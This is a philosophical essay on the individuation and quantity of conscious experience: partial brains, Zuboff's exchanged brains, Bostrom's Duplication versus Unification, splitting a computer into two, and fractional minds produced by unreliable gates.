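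But functionalists usually identify a mental state by its relations to other states. The activity in the man's tens region counted as thinking of twenty-three partly because of how it was connected to the units region. With that region gone, the same activity may no longer play the same role. According to neural holism, the contribution that activity in one part of the brain makes to experience depends on the rest of the brain. Removing the units region might then change what the man experiences when he thinks about the tens, or removing enough of his brain might end his experience altogether. A functionalist who wants Mallah's result has to say that each share depends on the organization of some limited part of the brain, and explain how large that part must be.

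Mallah's assumption is also harder to believe when very little of the brain is left. A visual system could perhaps keep its visual experience without the rest of the brain, but it is hard to see what share of it a single neuron would keep. Maudlin makes a related point about a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which somebody cuts all the connections between neurons and small devices then stimulate each neuron at the right moments. The neurons fire in the old pattern but no longer affect one another, so Maudlin says they no longer run the same program. A computationalist should therefore expect the shares of experience to disappear before the last neurons do. If so, partial consciousness explains how someone could lose sight and keep hearing, but not how the last bit of hearing disappears. Mallah allows that the experience might become more "fuzzy" as parts disappear, which brings back the question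 of what it is like to be partway through a change.

### What becomes of self-knowledge

Mallah uses the partial brain to argue against Chalmers's premise that rational people know their own experience. Someone whose visual system is missing but whose powers of belief and reasoning are intact could sincerely describe a bright red uniform while seeing nothing. Like Joe, he would be wrong about his experience and unable to find out.

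Chalmers could reply that his premise covers only people with the complete functional organization of a healthy person, which Joe has and a brain with large parts missing does not. He could therefore still claim that anyone with that organization knows his own experience. But he could no longer dismiss Joe's case just because it is absurd for a clear-headed person to be so wrong without showing any sign of it. If Mallah's case is possible, such an error can occur when the organization changes, and Chalmers would need a separate reason to think it can't occur when the organization stays the same.

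Mallah also suggests that if a partial brain can be wrong about having visual experience, an ordinary brain might be wrong to think that its experience has nonphysical features. This argument is weaker, because the partial brain goes wrong when something is missing, and Mallah acknowledges that the intact brain was right about having done a two-digit sum. At most, his case shows that believing one has an experience doesn't guarantee having it. It doesn't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

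Opponents of functionalism can use partial consciousness too. Mallah points out that a dualist could claim that only the biological parts of a brain produce experience. As chips replaced Joe's neurons, his experience would then lose one part after another, while the surviving neurons kept producing their shares at full strength. A functionalist can answer that a chip, unlike a recording, does everything the neuron did, and would respond correctly even to signals that never actually arrive. But this dualist doesn't think that doing the neuron's job is enough. And if Mallah's patient could fail to notice a loss of experience, the dualist doesn't need to explain why Joe fails to notice his.

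## Splitting one computer into two, and the number of experiences (1978–2008)

Joe and Mallah's patient each begin with a whole experience and end up with less. We can also look for fractions of an experience by turning one conscious system into two identical ones and asking how many experiences there are partway through. This assumes that the two systems have two experiences at the end, but Arnold Zuboff, the only philosopher Bostrom could find with an explicit view, thought there would still be one.

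### Zuboff's two brains

Zuboff had the idea as a schoolboy in 1961, when a friend read that Soviet scientists were trying to exchange the brains of dogs, and he had been defending it in print since 1978. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that a mad scientist has removed your brain and put it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other. Electrodes give both brains the stimulation yours would have received in your head, so you seem to be sitting and reading as before. Most of us would say there are now two experiences, exactly alike but distinct, like two ashtrays of the same design.

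The scientist then exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other brain, so quickly that the pattern of activity doesn't change. You are presumably still where you were, since it would be odd to say that you moved to the other end of the table with a quarter of your brain, or that your experience is now one quarter somebody else's. The same seems true after the second, third and fourth exchanges, by which time the two brains have swapped all their matter. Yet if the scientist had simply picked up both brains and switched them, we would say that you had moved. The final arrangement is the same either way, and Zuboff finds it implausible that your location could depend on how the brains were exchanged. He concludes that there was a single experience all along, occurring in both brains, so you were never at one end of the table rather than the other.

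Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. If a bookshop has two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*, you can cut both down the spine and swap their first halves, and there is still one novel and one Huck. If one copy burns, the novel survives in the other. Zuboff takes comfort in this, because in a large enough universe his own experience might continue elsewhere after his death.

### Types and tokens

Philosophers call the novel a type and its copies tokens. The word "noon" has four letters if we count tokens, but two if we count types. Your experience and your duplicate's clearly belong to the same type. The question is whether we should count experiences as we count novels or as we count copies.

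Bostrom called the two answers Duplication and Unification. On Duplication, when a conscious brain exists in duplicate, there are two numerically distinct streams of experience. On Unification, there is only one. Supervenience is compatible with both. It implies that the two brains have the same kind of experience, but each brain might produce its own, or a single experience might have two physical bases, either of which would have been enough to produce it. The question is also separate from how many people there are, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences, or two people might share a single experience.

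Zuboff's exchange doesn't refute Duplication. As Bostrom points out, a defender of Duplication can say that there are two experiences at every stage, one for each lump of brain matter. We may be unsure whether the two brains have changed places or have stayed put and traded their matter, but there are two either way. Similarly, after the cutting and swapping in the bookshop, it may be hard to say which copy is which, but there were always two. An experience also seems more like a copy than a novel in that it happens at a particular time and has causes and effects.

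According to computationalism, running a program produces the experience, and two computers running the same program carry out two runs, just as two performances of a song are two events. This counts against Unification, though the view may still appeal to a functionalist because a program is a type and remains one program however many computers run it.

Zuboff also has a statistical argument. Suppose someone drops a thousand coins and you find them all heads up. One person tells you that the coins are double-headed, and another that they are fair. You should believe the first, because a thousand fair coins would almost never all land heads. Zuboff thinks your existence gives you similar evidence that you didn't have to be made from particular atoms, since you would have needed extraordinary luck to exist if only certain atoms in a certain arrangement could have produced you. But even if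 this is right, it shows only that you could have been made of different matter. It doesn't follow that two brains existing at the same time share one experience, because you might be one person having two experiences.

Zuboff eventually went much further than Unification. He thinks that if one of the brains on the table feels a jab in the back while the other hears a familiar voice, both experiences are yours, and he argues that there is only one person in all conscious life. Unification doesn't require this, because it concerns only experiences that are exactly alike. The blogger Edralis reports that Zuboff still held in 2025 that exactly repeated content is experienced just once. Edralis illustrates the opposite possibility with someone who has exactly the same dream every night and so has many experiences with the same content. If the dream were a nightmare, Unification would imply that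 the second night added no suffering to the first.

### Bostrom's arguments for Duplication

Bostrom admits that a physicalist might dismiss the question as merely verbal, because both sides agree about the brains. He answers that Duplication and Unification have different implications for ethics and evidence, and that these implications may be part of what the two views mean. He then argues that Unification's implications are much harder to accept.

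Suppose someone is considering copying a brain in severe pain. If Duplication is true, this would create a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to do it. If Unification is true, there would be no more pain than before. Under Unification, it would also be less bad to torture someone if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere, which Bostrom finds far-fetched.

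A defender of Unification could reply that we should count sufferers instead of pains. If two people can share one experience, copying the brain may create a second person who is suffering, even though no new pain exists. This gives the right answer about torture. But a second sufferer then matters as much as a second pain would, and it is hard to say what difference it makes to deny that there are two pains.

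The argument becomes stronger if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks it quite likely is. Random physical processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any possible state, so in an infinite universe every such state would almost certainly exist somewhere, whatever we did. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* similarly concludes from cosmology that every history with a non-zero probability takes place in infinitely many regions. According to *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that in an infinite universe your nearest exact duplicate should, on average, be no more than 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. If Unification is true in such a universe, nobody can bring about a new experience. A torturer's victim would have a pain that was going to exist anyway. Bostrom thinks we should reject any view on which we cannot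 cause pain or pleasure.

Duplication solves only part of this problem. It implies that the torturer causes a pain that would not otherwise have existed. But if there are already infinitely many pains exactly like it, adding one does not increase their number. So on either view, someone who judges actions only by the total amount of pain in the universe has trouble explaining why the torture is wrong.

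Bostrom also appeals to intuition. He writes that if Unification were true, your brain might suddenly begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a sequence of states that had occurred elsewhere. This is a problem if only the first brain to reach a state produces the experience, but Zuboff's version of Unification avoids it. On his view, the experience is wholly present in every brain that has the right pattern, just as a novel is wholly present in every copy, so your experience would not stop at 10:34.

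### Measuring the temperature of the universe

Bostrom's argument about evidence starts from a problem he raised in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002). If the universe is so big that every possible observation occurs somewhere, it is hard to see how any observation could count against a theory of the universe.

His example is the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, whose temperature is about 2.7 K. Even if that is the true temperature, somewhere in an infinite universe an observer with a faulty instrument will read 3.1 K, and if the true temperature were 3.1 K, some observer would still read 2.7 K. Both theories therefore predict that both readings occur. Bostrom's solution is to compare how often each reading would occur under each theory. Suppose that one observer in a million gets the wrong one of these two readings, and that you should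 reason as if you were an observer picked at random. The probability that you will read 2.7 K is then 999,999 in a million if the true temperature is 2.7 K, and one in a million if it is 3.1 K. Reading 2.7 K therefore favors the 2.7 K theory by a factor of almost a million.

Unification removes the difference, because each exact experience would count once, however many brains had it. Suppose that every possible experience occurs in the universe, and that there are N exact ways to experience a reading of 2.7 K and M ways to experience a reading of 3.1 K. The fraction of these experiences that are of 2.7 K is N/(N + M) whichever theory is true, so the reading is no evidence for either. Bostrom notes that this holds even if N is much larger than M, because N and M are the same on both theories.

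The argument works only if the universe is infinite, or at least enormous. In a small universe, observers who get the same reading would still differ in what else they could see, hear and remember, so a common reading would occur in more distinct experiences than a rare one. Zuboff himself relies on this kind of variety when he discusses a hotel where the organizers of a game wake either every sleeper or only a few. He advises anyone who wakes to bet that everyone woke, because there would then be a greater variety of experiences of being right. But if every possible experience occurs, the true temperature doesn't affect the variety of experiences that include each reading.

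Duplication has a difficulty here too, because an infinite universe contains infinitely many readings of each kind, and we cannot divide one infinite total by the other. We would have to compare how often each kind occurs in larger and larger regions, or measure frequency some other way.

### Can one experience be more frequent than another?

In April 2008, Günther Greindl asked the Everything list, an email group about the idea that all possible worlds exist, for opinions on Bostrom's paper. Marchal (2008), in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, accepted Bostrom's defence of Duplication on the assumption that the physical world is fundamental, but dismissed the argument about ethics in an infinite universe as "wishful thinking".

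Marchal holds that if computationalism is true, the physical world is not fundamental, and the laws of physics come from the totality of possible computations. Every possible experience then occurs, as in Bostrom's infinite universe. Marchal thinks ethics still survives, because some histories (whole sequences of computational states) are more common than others. For example, when a woman is deciding whether to touch a hot stove, the experience of the burn exists whatever she does. But if she touches the stove, nearly all the histories that continue from her present state contain a burn, and if she doesn't, very few do, so she has a reason to keep her hand away.

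This also suggests how a defender of Unification could answer the argument about temperature. Reading 3.1 K might be one experience and reading 2.7 K another, with far more histories leading to the second. We could weight each experience by the number of histories that lead to it, and use these weights where Bostrom uses the number of observers. Bostrom assumed that if each experience exists only once, each must count equally, but this doesn't follow.

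But if an experience with twice the weight is twice as likely to be yours and gives twice as much reason to prevent it, weight has the same consequences as the number of experiences has under Duplication. By Bostrom's own test, the two views would then differ only about cases where more computations add no weight. Marchal accepts that there are such cases. In *Re: All feedback appreciated*, from May 2008, he wrote that a simulation adds weight only if it departs from the original at some point, and that exactly identical computations do not add up. Greindl had suggested that identical computations might count separately if they happened at different places and times, and that anyone who takes the physical world as fundamental should prefer Duplication.

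So Marchal's account does not resolve the case of the copied pain. It still implies that running a program in agony on a thousand computers, all sealed in identical virtual worlds, does no more harm than running it once. It is also unclear when a copy begins to count. Suppose two computers run in step on Monday and diverge on Friday. If the divergence means there were two pains on Monday, the amount of pain on Monday depends on what happened four days later. If it doesn't, two separate computers can share one pain until Friday and then stop sharing it because of a change in one that has no effect on the other.

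Marchal's complaint about wishful thinking has some force if the number of experiences is a further fact about the world, because such a fact need not fit our moral views. It has less force if, as Bostrom suggests, what we mean by "two pains" depends partly on what we should prevent and what we may infer. Either way, defenders of Unification must still answer the argument about temperature, and giving experiences weights comes close to conceding Bostrom's point.

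### From one copper wire to two

If Duplication is true, a second experience must appear at some point while one brain becomes two. Real brains are noisy, and two that began in the same state would soon drift apart. Bostrom therefore imagines a simulated mind in a simulated world, with a single deterministic program running both. Two identical computers running this program will go through the same states indefinitely. He starts with one computer made of copper wires and turns it into two:

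1. Signals pass along a copper wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the wire, dividing it into an upper and a lower half. No current crosses the plane.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts along the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

The same steps can split the logic gates and memory registers. Signal strength does not affect the computation, but Bostrom stipulates that the fourth step also includes adjusting the power supply so that each new computer has the same current and voltage as the original.

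There is one stream of experience at the first step and, if Duplication is true, there are two after the fourth. The second stream cannot begin at the second step, because imagining a plane through a wire does not change the wire. The fourth step only separates halves that the insulation has already made independent, and it would be strange if the number of experiences depended on the distance between them. That leaves the third step, when the insulation is added, as the point where the second stream begins.

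The insulation removes a counterfactual dependence between the two halves. Before the third step, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half, so the two halves could not have carried out different computations. With the insulation in place, giving part of the upper computer a different input would change its computation without affecting the lower one. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence helps determine how many minds there are. He gets the same result from Klein's account, on which a part's dispositions matter. Before the third step, the upper half has no disposition of its own to block a signal, because the signal could pass through the lower half. Afterwards, each half has a full set of parts with their own dispositions.

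But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulation doesn't stop anything that was happening. Anyone who shares Maudlin's view that experience depends only on actual physical activity will find it hard to believe that inserting the insulation creates a second mind. They could give up Duplication, or they could say that the undivided wire already had two streams, one for each half. But on the second option, a thick wire seems to carry more experience than a thin one. A computationalist who already accepts that unused capacities can determine whether there is any pain has less reason to object to the claim that they can determine whether there is one pain or two.

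### Doubling the computer piece by piece

The third step can also happen gradually, most obviously by insulating one component at a time. Bostrom first supposes that someone splits every component into two parallel copies but joins their outputs again before the next component. Every gate now exists twice, but if one copy failed, the other would keep the computation going, and the computer never runs two independent processes for longer than a single operation. A single gate does far too little to support an experience, so there is still only one stream of experience.

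The engineer then lets the parallel paths run through two components before they join, then three, and so on, until a large part of the computer has an insulated duplicate. If this part stays insulated for long enough, relative to the computer's speed, part of the experience begins to occur twice. By Bostrom's test, an experience has a second copy if the insulated segment's computation would have generated it on its own. When the segment includes the whole computer, there are two complete streams of experience.

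Suppose the program simulates a man listening to a song while he looks at a lamp, and the insulated segment contains everything responsible for hearing the song. There are then two experiences of the song and one of the lamp. If the segment grows to include the lamp's colour, there are also two experiences of the colour. There is never half an experience of the song. Similarly, a library with a complete encyclopedia and a second set of volumes A to M might be said to have one and a half encyclopedias, but every volume is whole. So this kind of partial duplication is not especially puzzling, at least for someone who already accepts that an experience can have parts.

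Like Mallah's argument, the test assumes that a part can produce its share of the experience without the rest. If neural holism is true, a second stream might appear only once the segment is much larger, perhaps nearly the whole computer.

Bostrom also doesn't say how many gates a segment needs before it produces any experience. He doesn't have to, since the same question arises for a single computer built gate by gate. If there is no sharp answer for that computer, it may sometimes be indeterminate whether a small second fragment of experience exists. But uncertainty about whether there is a second experience of the song gives no reason to think that there are 1.5 of them. To argue for fractional quantities, Bostrom needed a change that affects every part of the experience equally, such as insulating the whole computer at once with a leaky sheet.

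## Bostrom's argument for fractional quantities of experience (2006)

Suppose the engineer who is dividing the copper computer slides a sheet of insulation through the whole machine at once. At first the sheet is too thin to block any current, and she gradually thickens it until nothing gets through. Bostrom models the leaky sheet as a set of random switches that join the upper and lower halves of every wire, gate and memory register. At any moment, each switch lets a signal across with probability P. When P is 1, the halves work as a single computer, as they did before she inserted the sheet, and when P is 0, they are two computers. If Duplication is true, two identical conscious systems have two experiences, so the number of experiences rises from one to two as P falls from 1 to 0.

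In between, the outcome depends on how often the switches change. If each switch settles at random before the program starts and then stays fixed, some parts of the computer have insulated duplicates and others don't, just as when the engineer insulated one component at a time. The simulated man might then have two experiences of the song and one of the lamp. If the switches change constantly and P is high, signals keep crossing between the halves, so they can't work independently and there is only one stream of experience.

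But a switch with a high P can still happen to be off. If P is 0.9 and only a hundred switch settings matter, the chance that all of them are off is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and for a real program it would be far smaller. Bostrom asks us to imagine that it happens anyway, so that no signal crosses the sheet and the two halves run the whole program without affecting each other. This is a reason to count two experiences. On the other hand, only chance kept the halves apart, since signals would almost certainly have crossed if one half had received a different input.

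Bostrom suggests that a system has to be somewhat reliable to run a program at all. Otherwise its states match the program's only by accident. Since reliability comes in degrees, duplication seems to come in degrees too. The second experience would include both the song and the lamp, but there would be less than one full extra experience of either. He asks whether we should then say there are, for example, 1.78 experiences, all exactly alike.

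The example assumes that the undivided computer has exactly one experience, but some philosophers doubt that functionalists are entitled to assume this. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that on standard functionalism, copying a person molecule by molecule would result in three persons, or perhaps only one, instead of two. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, ask why the insulation should be necessary, since if the states of the whole computer match the program, the states of its top half already seem to match it. Bostrom can answer that the halves have no separate dispositions until something separates them. But his case for fractions doesn't depend on this answer, because a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same problem.

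### A computer that gets lucky

An AND gate should output 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines one that follows this rule 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks its output at random. If it picks 0 and 1 equally often, half of its random outputs will be right, so it gives the right output 97.5 per cent of the time. A computer made of such gates will usually get the wrong answer in a long calculation. Very occasionally, though, it will go through exactly the same states as a perfect computer.

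Suppose a perfect computer running a certain program would feel a burning pain. Bostrom thinks whether the lucky computer also feels it depends on why its gates gave the right outputs, and he describes three cases.

In two of them, each gate has a reliable core and a chance device that sometimes disables the core and sets the output itself. If no core is disabled during the run, every gate works normally, and Bostrom says that we may judge, using Klein's account of implementation in terms of dispositions, that the computer ran the program. If some cores are disabled but the chance devices happen to give the outputs that the cores would have given, those gates aren't exercising the dispositions that the program requires, so he judges that the computer only mimicked the program.

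This second verdict seems harsh if only one gate among billions fails for an instant. It would be more natural to say that the computer ran nearly all of the program. If the failures were all in the part responsible for seeing, the chance devices would be like the signals that replace missing tissue in Mallah's partial brain, and the experience might lack only its visual part. To argue for fractional quantities, Bostrom needs a case in which the failures affect every part of the experience equally.

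In his remaining case, the gates have no reliable core for anything to disable. Each gate is probabilistic by nature, and its only disposition is a tendency to give one output more often than the other:

| Inputs | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The wires, memory cells and other gates have similar tendencies. With some luck, this computer also goes through exactly the states a perfect one would. But here we can't ask whether any gate failed and gave the right output by accident, because each gate happened to do the likelier of the two things it was disposed to do.

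### From one mind to 0.85 of a mind

Bostrom's main argument is about a series of computers of this last kind. We can set it out as follows:

1. A computer made of perfectly reliable gates runs the program and feels the pain.
2. A machine whose gates give random outputs, unrelated to their inputs, does not run the program, even if by some miracle it goes through all the same states. It feels no pain.
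3. A series of machines leads from the first to the second. Every gate becomes very slightly less reliable at each step, but all the machines are lucky and go through the same states.
4. It is implausible that a tiny loss of reliability would take away the whole pain.
5. The pain can't disappear one part at a time, because all the gates become less reliable together.
6. So some machines in the series have the whole pain, but to a lesser degree.

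Bostrom proposes that the quantity of pain decreases along the series. A machine in the middle might have 0.85 of a mind, or 0.85 of a stream of experience, and two such machines would presumably have 1.7 together. He explains numbers between one and two in the leaky computer the same way. Each gate and its partner across the sheet can act as one larger component, which has a certain probability of responding to their inputs separately and a certain probability of pooling them.

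Bostrom gives two replies to the natural objection that a pain either occurs or doesn't. The first is that the machines don't change abruptly from running the program to not running it, so it would be arbitrary to suppose that the experience changes abruptly. The second is that if Duplication is true, the existence of an experience is not all-or-nothing, since there may be one, two or more copies of it. The second reply gives little support to fractional quantities, because things that can be counted in whole numbers, such as goals in football, need not come in fractions.

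Bostrom relies on his comparison between one sufferer and two to explain what there is less of when the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3. He adds that if we want to talk about subjects as well as experiences, perhaps we should say that there can be a fraction of a subject too.

In the lucky run, all the gates have already given their outputs, and there is supposed to be 0.3 of a pain for certain, so the fall from 1 to 0.3 isn't a change in the chance that someone is in pain. When one of two sufferers recovers, we can say whose pain has gone and whose remains. But nobody recovers when a single pain falls to 0.3, so comparing the two cases doesn't help us understand how one person could have less than one pain.

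The comparison also depends on Duplication more than Bostrom acknowledges. He says that the unreliable computer would force us to consider fractions even if we rejected Duplication, and we would still have to say something about the machines in the middle. But according to Unification, two people with exactly similar pains share one pain. On that view, there isn't less pain when only one of them has it, so the comparison can't explain what 0.3 of a pain would be. And if a reliable computer elsewhere were already running the same program, the lucky machine's 0.3 would presumably add nothing to the existing pain.

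### Less experience, or no fact about whether there is any

When people stop using a path across a field, the grass slowly grows over it. For a few weeks there may be no fact about whether there is still a path, but nobody would say that the field had 0.85 paths at the start of those weeks and 0.3 at the end.

The machines in the middle of Bostrom's series could be borderline cases of pain in the same way. This fits premises 1 to 5. There would be no particular machine at which we could say the pain stopped, and no stage at which only part of the pain remained. So the premises don't establish that anything has the pain to a lesser degree. To establish that, we would also need a reason to think that experience, unlike a path, can't be indeterminate.

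Bostrom allows that it may be indeterminate whether the middle machines run the program. Even then, he says, we could treat fractional numbers of minds as a more precise version of our concept of a mind, which would let us state definite truths that the old concept is too imprecise to express. Scientists did something similar when they began to measure temperature instead of only calling things hot or cold. He thinks this would matter only to theory for now, but that people might one day build systems for which knowing the fraction was ethically important.

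But people who disagree about whether lukewarm soup is hot can all agree that it is at 45 degrees, because the thermometer measures what they were already judging roughly. In the lucky computer, we can measure how reliable the gates are. Calling a certain level of reliability "0.3 of a pain" describes the gates more precisely, but it doesn't show that there is less suffering. When Bostrom argued for Duplication, he said that an arbitrary convention about words couldn't settle whether copying a brain in pain was wrong. Such a convention also can't settle whether it is worse to run one reliable computer in agony or three at 0.3.

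Bostrom could try to choose the fractions by their consequences for ethics and evidence, as he did when he argued that two pains are worse than one. That argument worked because most people already believe that torturing a second person makes things worse, but hardly anyone has a view about how bad it is to run a program that produces pain on a computer that finishes it only by luck.

Bostrom also points out that fractional quantities of experience are compatible with a sharp boundary between having experience and lacking it. So 0.85 of a mind means an amount of experience, not that "there is a mind here" is mostly true, which would only rename indeterminacy. But his argument gives us no more reason to accept his view than to accept that the middle machines are borderline cases.

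He also says little about why the pain couldn't become fainter. He can't rely on Chalmers's argument that experience doesn't fade, because that argument is about systems with the same functional organization, and less reliable gates change the organization. He could say that any pain would probably feel the same because the machine goes through the same sequence of states, including the same thoughts about the pain. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the program determines what an experience is like. But anyone who thinks noise in the gates dulls the pain would have to accept that the lucky machine misreports how much it hurts.

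### Trying to calculate the fraction

Bostrom says that the quantity of experience would vary smoothly with how deterministic the components are, or at least the dispositions that the run activates, but he gives no formula. There are several ways to turn this into a number, and they give very different results. The calculations below are illustrations and do not come from his paper.

One possibility is to use the chance that the whole run would be faultless. If each step goes right with probability 0.99, the chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004. Another possibility is to use the reliability of a typical gate, however long the program is. A gate with a random output is still right half the time, so we can double the probability of a right output and subtract 1, which gives such a gate a score of zero. A gate that is right with probability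 0.99 then scores 0.98.

| Chance that a step goes right | Faultless run of 100 steps | Faultless run of 1,000 steps | Per-gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 0.8 |

The measure based on faultless runs makes the quantity of experience depend on how we divide up time. If each step has a 0.99 chance of being faultless, a pain lasting 200 steps has a quantity of 0.13 when we treat it as one run. If we treat it as two runs of 100 steps, each half has a quantity of 0.37, although the computer is the same. Under this measure, richer experiences would also tend to have smaller quantities. If the simulated man looks at a lamp while he listens to a song, the computer has to perform more operations, with more chances for error, so there would be less of his experience of the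 song than if he had shut his eyes.

The per-gate score avoids both problems, but it doesn't fit well with the reason for positing fractions, which was that an unreliable computer mimics a program only by luck. A computer that performs each step correctly with probability 0.99 would complete a program of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, yet by this measure it has 98 per cent of a full experience when it does.

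Even a single component can be scored on more than one reasonable scale. Suppose a wire transmits a 0 or a 1 correctly with probability 0.9. On the scale above, it scores 0.8. Engineers often measure how much information gets through a noisy wire, which gives this one a score of about 0.53. Both scales give 1 for a perfect wire and 0 for a useless one, and both change smoothly in between. So we can't use Bostrom's argument to choose between them, even though the first implies about 50% more pain than the second.

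*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) instead defines the amount of a conscious computation as the largest number of independent implementations of it. This gives whole numbers and prevents us from counting one process many times just because we can describe it in many ways. But it doesn't settle the intermediate cases, because we would still have to decide whether a computer that got lucky implements the program at all, and whether the two halves of the leaky computer are independent.

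### Brains are unreliable too

These problems apply to brains as well as strange computers, because brains also contain unreliable parts. A signal that reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, often fails to release any of the chemical that would carry it across. If the quantity of an experience were the chance that every such step went right, ordinary human pain would hardly exist. Even if each step had a 0.99 chance of going right, the chance of a million right steps in a row would have more than four thousand zeros after the decimal point. The per-gate score would be less extreme, but if it counted every failed transmission as an error, people would still have only a fraction of the pain of a reliable computer running the same program.

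A better response is to deny that the synapse has gone wrong, because the brain's program may require it to transmit only some signals. Campero and colleagues cite Chalmers's remark that probabilistic automata, whose rules give only the probability of each next state, are paradigm cases of computational systems. If the brain runs a probabilistic program, a synapse that transmits half of its signals may be working exactly as the program specifies.

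But then the same is true of Bostrom's gates. A gate that is right with probability 0.99 is an imperfect AND gate, but it perfectly implements the table that describes it. The computer made of these gates also fully implements a probabilistic program. Whether that program is enough for pain depends on which programs produce experience. Some programs in the series may be enough and others not, with borderline cases in between. We need the idea of partly running a program only if we compare the computer with the deterministic program.

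The result also depends on what we count as a component. Suppose three gates perform each operation in parallel, each gate is right with probability 0.99, and a perfect device takes the majority answer. Each group of three is then right with probability 0.9997. Over 1,000 operations, the chance of a faultless run is about 0.74 if we count each group as one gate, but less than one in a trillion if all 3,000 gate outputs have to be right. There would be most of a pain on the first count and almost none on the second.

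Something similar may happen in brains. According to Campero and colleagues, Earl Miller's laboratory has shown that the exact neurons that maintain a memory vary from trial to trial. Miller concludes that the memory depends on something at a higher level, and he favours the brain's electric fields. A functionalist could instead say that it depends on a large population of neurons whose overall activity is much more reliable than that of individual neurons. If so, human beings may have nearly a full unit of experience after all, but we would need to know the right level of description to calculate the quantity.

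Using extra parts for reliability also makes it harder to count experiences. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) considers a computer that carries out every computation twice, to be safe. If we count duplicate simulations separately, it seems we must count this computer as two observers. On Bostrom's account, there is one experience if the computer combines the results after every operation, and two if it runs the whole program twice on separate circuits and compares the answers only at the end.

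### Which functionalists can accept fractions

In the lucky run, the probabilistic computer goes through the same states as a perfect one and gives the same reports. It differs only in its dispositions. Functional organization includes dispositions, so a functionalist can say that the two computers have different amounts of experience and still hold that organization determines experience. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance doesn't rule this out, because the computers are not functional isomorphs.

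Computationalists who require counterfactual dependence can most easily accept fractional quantities of experience. They already deny that a film of a turnstile runs the turnstile's program. In Bostrom's series, each gate's output depends less and less on its inputs, and finally not at all. If this dependence determines whether there is pain, it is natural to wonder whether less dependence would mean less pain.

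A functionalist who identifies pain by its typical causes and effects has less reason to talk about fractions of a pain. A state can have its typical role even if some of its causal connections occasionally fail, so a slightly unreliable computer would have a whole pain. If the connections became weak enough, it might be unclear whether the state still had the role, but that would make it a borderline case of pain rather than a fraction of one.

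Others agree with Maudlin that only what actually happens can matter. Campero and colleagues list this among the objections to the view that computation determines consciousness. They report Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping events that would otherwise have occurred, since stopping a neuron that wasn't going to fire anyway would do nothing. Fractional quantities make the objection harder to answer, because the amount of pain would depend on how likely the gates were to do what they in fact did.

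A believer in dispositions can reply that a gate's tendency is a property it has during the run. But we can't make all of Bostrom's distinctions between his cases by looking only at how gates respond to inputs. For example, a gate with a reliable core might fail 2 per cent of the time and then output 0 or 1 with equal probability. It would be right 99 per cent of the time, whatever its inputs, so it would have the same table of output probabilities as the gate that is probabilistic by nature.

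Yet Bostrom says that if no core fails, the first kind of computer has run the program, whereas the second kind may produce only a fraction of an experience. A functionalist who treats gates as the basic components can't accept both claims, because the two computers have the same organization at that level and have gone through the same states. To accept both, she has to say that the organization inside the gates matters too. If the probabilistic gates have no further structure, as Bostrom supposes, then the computers differ in that only the first kind has a certain mechanism inside its gates.

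Some functionalists would reject any difference in quantity. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes a view on which only the functionality of information processing defines consciousness, so how or how often a physical system carries out the processing should not affect the experience. On this view, many copies of a simulated person might correspond to a single set of experiences. Someone who holds this view could accept that the lucky computer fails to do the required processing, but not that it does the processing and has 0.3 of the resulting experience.

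One could also reject computationalism because of fractional minds. Campero and colleagues place them, along with the division of one computer into two, among challenges that would make consciousness in digital machines impossible if they succeeded. But rejecting computationalism wouldn't remove the problem. Someone who thinks that only living neurons produce experience can imagine a brain whose neurons respond less and less reliably to one another, until they fire at random. If the neurons still happened to fire in exactly the right pattern, this person would have to choose between the same answers.

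### Fading in quantity

Bostrom thinks that fractional quantities undermine Chalmers's argument that experience can't fade. If the quantity of Joe's experience fell as chips replaced his neurons, but its quality stayed the same, he wouldn't be failing to notice any change in what it was like. Bostrom claims only that this argument for organizational invariance has a gap, and he allows that there may be other good reasons to accept the principle.

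Mogensen replies that this isn't enough, because we also need to know what happens in the rest of the series, which runs from Dave, with his ordinary brain, to Robot, with none of his neurons left. If a fall in quantity always leaves the quality of experience unchanged, Robot still has the experience, as Chalmers says. If the quality stays the same until the last step and all experience then stops, vivid experience disappears suddenly. Chalmers had also dismissed that possibility, and Bostrom didn't object.

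Bostrom could accept the sudden disappearance but deny that it is the kind Chalmers rejected. When someone drinks a glass of red wine through a straw, the remaining wine stays just as red until it is all gone, so the last sip removes all the remaining redness but very little wine. Similarly, if the quantity of experience had already fallen almost to zero, the last replacement would remove only a tiny amount. Chalmers objected that a sudden loss would require a jump in the laws of nature, but here the quantity wouldn't jump.

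But this reply implies that just before the last step, a head full of silicon with a single neuron left would have a vivid experience of a whole basketball game, in a minute quantity. Anyone who thinks experience depends on living tissue will wonder how one living cell could be enough for that. Alternatively, the experience loses parts or becomes indeterminate at some earlier stage, but then a fall in quantity doesn't fully describe the change.

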